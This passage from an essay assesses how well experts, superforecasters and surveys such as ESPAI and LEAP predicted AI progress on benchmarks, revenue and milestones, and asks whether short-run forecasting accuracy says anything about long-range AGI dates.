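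Specialists in AI and climate technology expected more progress in their fields than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Specialists may tend to be optimistic about their own field, and that optimism may just happen to have been justified in AI.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public did much worse, at about the level of the bottom 3% of participants.

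Individual forecasters nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

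### ESPAI's task milestones

In the first ESPAI in 2016, AI researchers estimated when AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do each of 32 narrower tasks. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, graded their median answers in February 2023. It judged that AI had achieved 10 of the tasks, and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine by then.

To calculate a Brier score, Rethink Priorities credited the researchers with the highest of the three probabilities whose date had passed, or with 10% if none had. Its table of results allows a reader to reconstruct the calculation:

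| Credited chance | Tasks | Achieved | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Total | 32 | 10 | 6.80, or 0.21 per task |

Most of the total comes from six tasks that AI achieved despite being credited with only a 10% chance of doing so, such as transcribing speech and writing simple Python programs. The rounding makes these forecasts look worse than they were. For example, researchers had given transcription a 10% chance within five years and a 50% chance within ten, so their real forecast for early 2023 was well above 10%.

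The researchers judged the overall pace well. Their forecasts scored about 0.21, where lower is better, and would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, or 0.29 if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner. They were less good at predicting which tasks AI would achieve first. Giving all 32 tasks the same 31% chance, the share that AI actually achieved, would also have scored about 0.21. Their ranking still had some value, because the score worsened to 0.31 when Rethink Priorities shuffled the forecasts among the tasks. AI had improved faster than they expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics.

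The results depend on who judges them. AI Impacts defined a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to, which outsiders can't observe. Rethink Priorities therefore counted only public achievements, and thought the true number could be anywhere from 7 to 15. It first accepted that AI could beat the best players of the computer game *StarCraft*, but changed its mind because an AI had beaten Serral, one of the best, only while he played under heavy restrictions. It also first judged that AI could not explain its moves in a game, but changed its mind after the grader played Scrabble with ChatGPT and found its explanations good.

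One disputed task can change how accurate the forecasts appear. Rethink Priorities didn't think AI could yet write a history essay that would get high marks at secondary school, but Alexander did. Counting the essay as achieved worsens the score from 0.21 to 0.24, which is barely better than answering 50% every time.

Alexander compared each achievement with the year by which researchers had given it a 50% chance of happening. For the 2016 survey, he found that six tasks were early and six were late, including folding laundry. Only one task, beating people at the video game *Angry Birds*, also missed the year by which researchers had given it a 90% chance.

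He graded the 2022 survey by the same method, and its forecasts were far less accurate. Nine achievements came earlier than the median forecast and none came late. Researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening by then. Respondents may have misread the tasks that AI had already achieved, but they were equally wrong about those that ChatGPT achieved a few months later. The order in which they expected AI to achieve the tasks had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

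Alexander suspects that researchers habitually predict that AI will manage moderately hard tasks in five to ten years, whatever the year. That was about right in 2016, but by 2022 many of those tasks were months away. If he is right, the first survey did well partly by luck.

More of these forecasts can soon be checked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that researchers surveyed in 2023 gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to do each of these tasks by 2028: build a payment website from scratch, write a song that passes for a popular musician's, and download and fine-tune a language model without help.

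### LEAP's early misses

LEAP's survey wave of 20 November to 20 December 2025 included a question about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the wave closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure of 33% on one set of problems.

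A reader's comment under that article makes the result less dramatic. The set held only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best models before it had solved one each, covering three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added two to the problems AI could solve. On a set this small, luck alone could easily move a score by 12 points. The forecast question is about the record score, so a lucky run on one set counts even if later sets prove harder. The experts still look too cautious, because solving just two of the 15 problems would have brought AI close to their forecast for 2026.

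The April and May 2026 wave covered METR's 80% time horizon. METR times skilled people on a range of software tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 80%. A model with a three-hour horizon usually succeeds at tasks that take a person three hours, though the model may finish them much sooner.

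METR's result during fieldwork, 3.1 hours, already exceeded the public's forecast for the end of 2026. The forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters could be right only if progress almost stopped for the rest of the year.

Their longer-range forecasts look more doubtful. The median expert expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2030. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, so reaching eight in mid-2030 would mean doubling only about once every three years. Yet the horizon had just doubled from 1.5 hours during a single survey wave. The superforecasters' date of 2028 is more plausible, since it allows about 18 months per doubling.

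### Todd's comparison

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with about 18 months of AI progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that experts had done better but still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. He suggests that what they expected in six months usually happened in six to 18.

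Todd is a member of LEAP's panel, and had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. His conclusion suits that argument, but he reports his own mistakes too. Some of his main comparisons are:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Share of work assisted by AI, end of 2025 | Most expected 4% | 5.7% |
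| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the current rate, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Year AI solves a long-standing mathematical problem | About 2054 (ESPAI, December 2024) | OpenAI claimed a solution in September 2026 |

(The experts' and the public's FrontierMath forecasts come from Murphy and colleagues.)

The clearest miss was on FrontierMath. Murphy and colleagues report that only 23% of the experts expected a score of at least 90% by 2030, and AI passed that more than three years early. Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026. He thinks he went wrong partly by reasoning in percentage points. On most tests, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, so scores rise slowly at first but soon rise quickly.

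The figure for AI-assisted work is much less certain. The revised study behind LEAP's starting figure estimates the share in late 2024 at between 1.6% and 6.6%. The 5.7% for the end of 2025 falls within that range, so it may reflect the difficulty of measuring such work as much as fast adoption.

In mathematics, whether a forecast came true can depend heavily on the question's rules. OpenAI claims to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem and hundreds of other open problems. Todd mostly accepts this, but notes that the formal check of the first result could take years. He calls his forecast of a 7% chance by December 2027 "woefully off". But under the rule that Mayland found, a solution published in September 2026 can't count before September 2028. If Todd was answering LEAP's question, his forecast will score about 0.005, which is excellent, even if the solution is correct. The experts'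 median of 20.4% for 2030 is harder to judge, because the only earlier winner waited seven years between publication and acceptance.

Todd's choice of questions probably exaggerates how much forecasters underestimated the pace of progress. The largest errors concern mathematics, programming and AI companies' revenue, where progress has been unusually fast. Several of these errors reflect the same unexpected progress, as did those on the olympiad and the tests in the 2022 tournament.

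Checking forecasts before their deadline adds another bias. Suppose one person forecasts a record of three hours by December and another forecasts twelve, and in October the record stands at six. The first forecast has already proved too low, but the second could still come true. An early check will therefore find more forecasts that underestimated progress than overestimated it, even if both errors are equally common.

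Todd's ranking of the groups isn't consistent either. Superforecasters did badly on the tests of the 2022 tournament, but they gave the highest of the three forecasts for METR's horizon in 2026 and the earliest date for eight-hour tasks. Company leaders are hard to rank because they rarely give probabilities in public and weren't answering the same questions. Todd's rule is also generous to them. If something predicted to take six months takes 18, it has taken three times as long as predicted, and with the same proportional error, something predicted to take two years would take six years.

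Even with these corrections, the misses on AI's abilities are strongly skewed in one direction. Todd's own record is less one-sided than he makes it sound. He says three of his LEAP forecasts fell within his stated ranges and two were much too slow. If those ranges run from the 25th to the 75th percentile, as LEAP asks, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss about that often, though not necessarily on the same side both times.

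### Forecasts that ran too fast

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a different picture of how predictable AI has been. It analyses forecasts for the end of 2025 from a survey of 421 AI enthusiasts. The website AI Digest recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

| Measure | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
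|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the current rate | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
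| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

On mathematics and machine-learning research, the median forecast was almost exactly right. Some forecasters were helped by the results of OpenAI's o3 model, which appeared around the time of the survey and raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%. Even so, the enthusiasts seem to have judged better how fast scores were rising, since LEAP's experts expected only 75% on FrontierMath by 2030.

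Forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified and expected AI to become a much bigger public worry than it did. But they underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half. The starting figure they saw in the survey was out of date, though Epoch AI calculates that this explains only a small part of the error. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, far below actual revenue.

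People underestimated AI revenue, which is one measure of adoption, more than they underestimated most test scores. The record therefore doesn't fit a simple story in which AI's abilities improve quickly while its use in the economy lags behind. The broader economy has been slower to change. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. Employers' forecasts of their own use of AI have also been about right.

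Experts underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, but their forecasts about machines in the physical world are the most likely to prove too fast. Driverless cars provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024, and the median LEAP expert expected 7.3% in 2027, which would require the share to triple every year. Mayland assumed it would double every year, which gives 2.2%. He told the Forecasting Research Institute that other forecasters may have given too little weight to the need to satisfy regulators city by city.

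Before ChatGPT, there was also weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasts of AI were biased towards faster progress. This evidence comes from a July 2021 analysis of 64 settled questions, cited in Open Philanthropy (2023), a study of 111 AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. Forecasters who corrected for that bias in 2022 would have made their next errors larger.

*AI 2027*, an aggressive forecast in which AI soon takes over much of AI research, has a mixed record. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. But the scenario had the leading AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

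### What short-run accuracy says about distant dates

The case for using short-run results to judge long-range forecasts is that distant forecasts usually rest on nearer ones. An expert who expects AI to manage eight-hour software tasks in 2030 and AGI in 2050 has some idea of how one leads towards the other. If AI manages those tasks in 2027, that idea needs correcting. There is also some evidence that people who forecast well on one subject do well on others, so their skill plausibly carries over to longer periods.

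But the early milestone doesn't determine how large the correction should be. If the expert thinks AGI will take 20 years from the software milestone, the new date is 2047. If everything is moving four times as fast as the expert believed, the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 shrink to six, and AGI arrives in 2032.

The main argument against judging long-run forecasts by short-run accuracy is that the two kinds of forecast can depend on different beliefs. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who expects human-level AI to take decades. Much of their disagreement is about how well test scores measure progress towards machines that can do everything. Two people could forecast next year's scores equally well and still differ by decades on AGI, so their accuracy on test scores wouldn't show which of them was right about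 AGI.

A method can also do well on short-run questions but fail over longer periods. In the 2022 tournament, extrapolating a trend did at least as well as the forecasters. Extrapolation works for a year or two on many subjects, but a date for AGI depends on whether the trend continues for decades and on how hard the last few tasks turn out to be.

So far, the evidence shows no connection between the accuracy of people's short-run forecasts and their longer-run expectations. In the tournament, the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100 were all close to zero. In Epoch AI's analysis, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance.

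Neither result proves that short-run skill is useless. Thirty-eight questions give only a rough measure of each person's accuracy, which makes any real correlation look weaker. Even with all 169 participants, a correlation below about 0.15 would probably have gone undetected. The tournament also compared accuracy with views about risk, and someone can be good at predicting when AGI will arrive but bad at judging whether it will be dangerous.

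The researchers ESPAI surveyed in 2016 and 2022 came from the same two conferences and answered the same questions, but the 2016 forecasts looked very good when Alexander graded them and the 2022 forecasts looked very bad. The survey's good record at one time did not predict how its next forecasts would do, so it is hard to see how that record could justify confidence in a date in the 2040s.

Alexander still thinks the long-range forecasts are worth having. He argues that people who dismiss them still rely on their own guesses about when AI will arrive, which are likely to be worse. That is a fair reason to use the surveys' dates as a starting point, with a wide margin. The recent misses justify moving forecasts for mathematics and programming tests earlier, but they are much weaker grounds for moving dates that also depend on robots, regulation or the hardest tenth of jobs.

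The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030, and the results will show for the first time whether the people who were accurate over three years are also accurate over eight. One question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, their scores will be 0.98 and 0.83, a bad result for both. If he doesn't, their scores will be 0.0001 and 0.0081, and the difference will be almost no evidence of which group better predicts when AGI will come.
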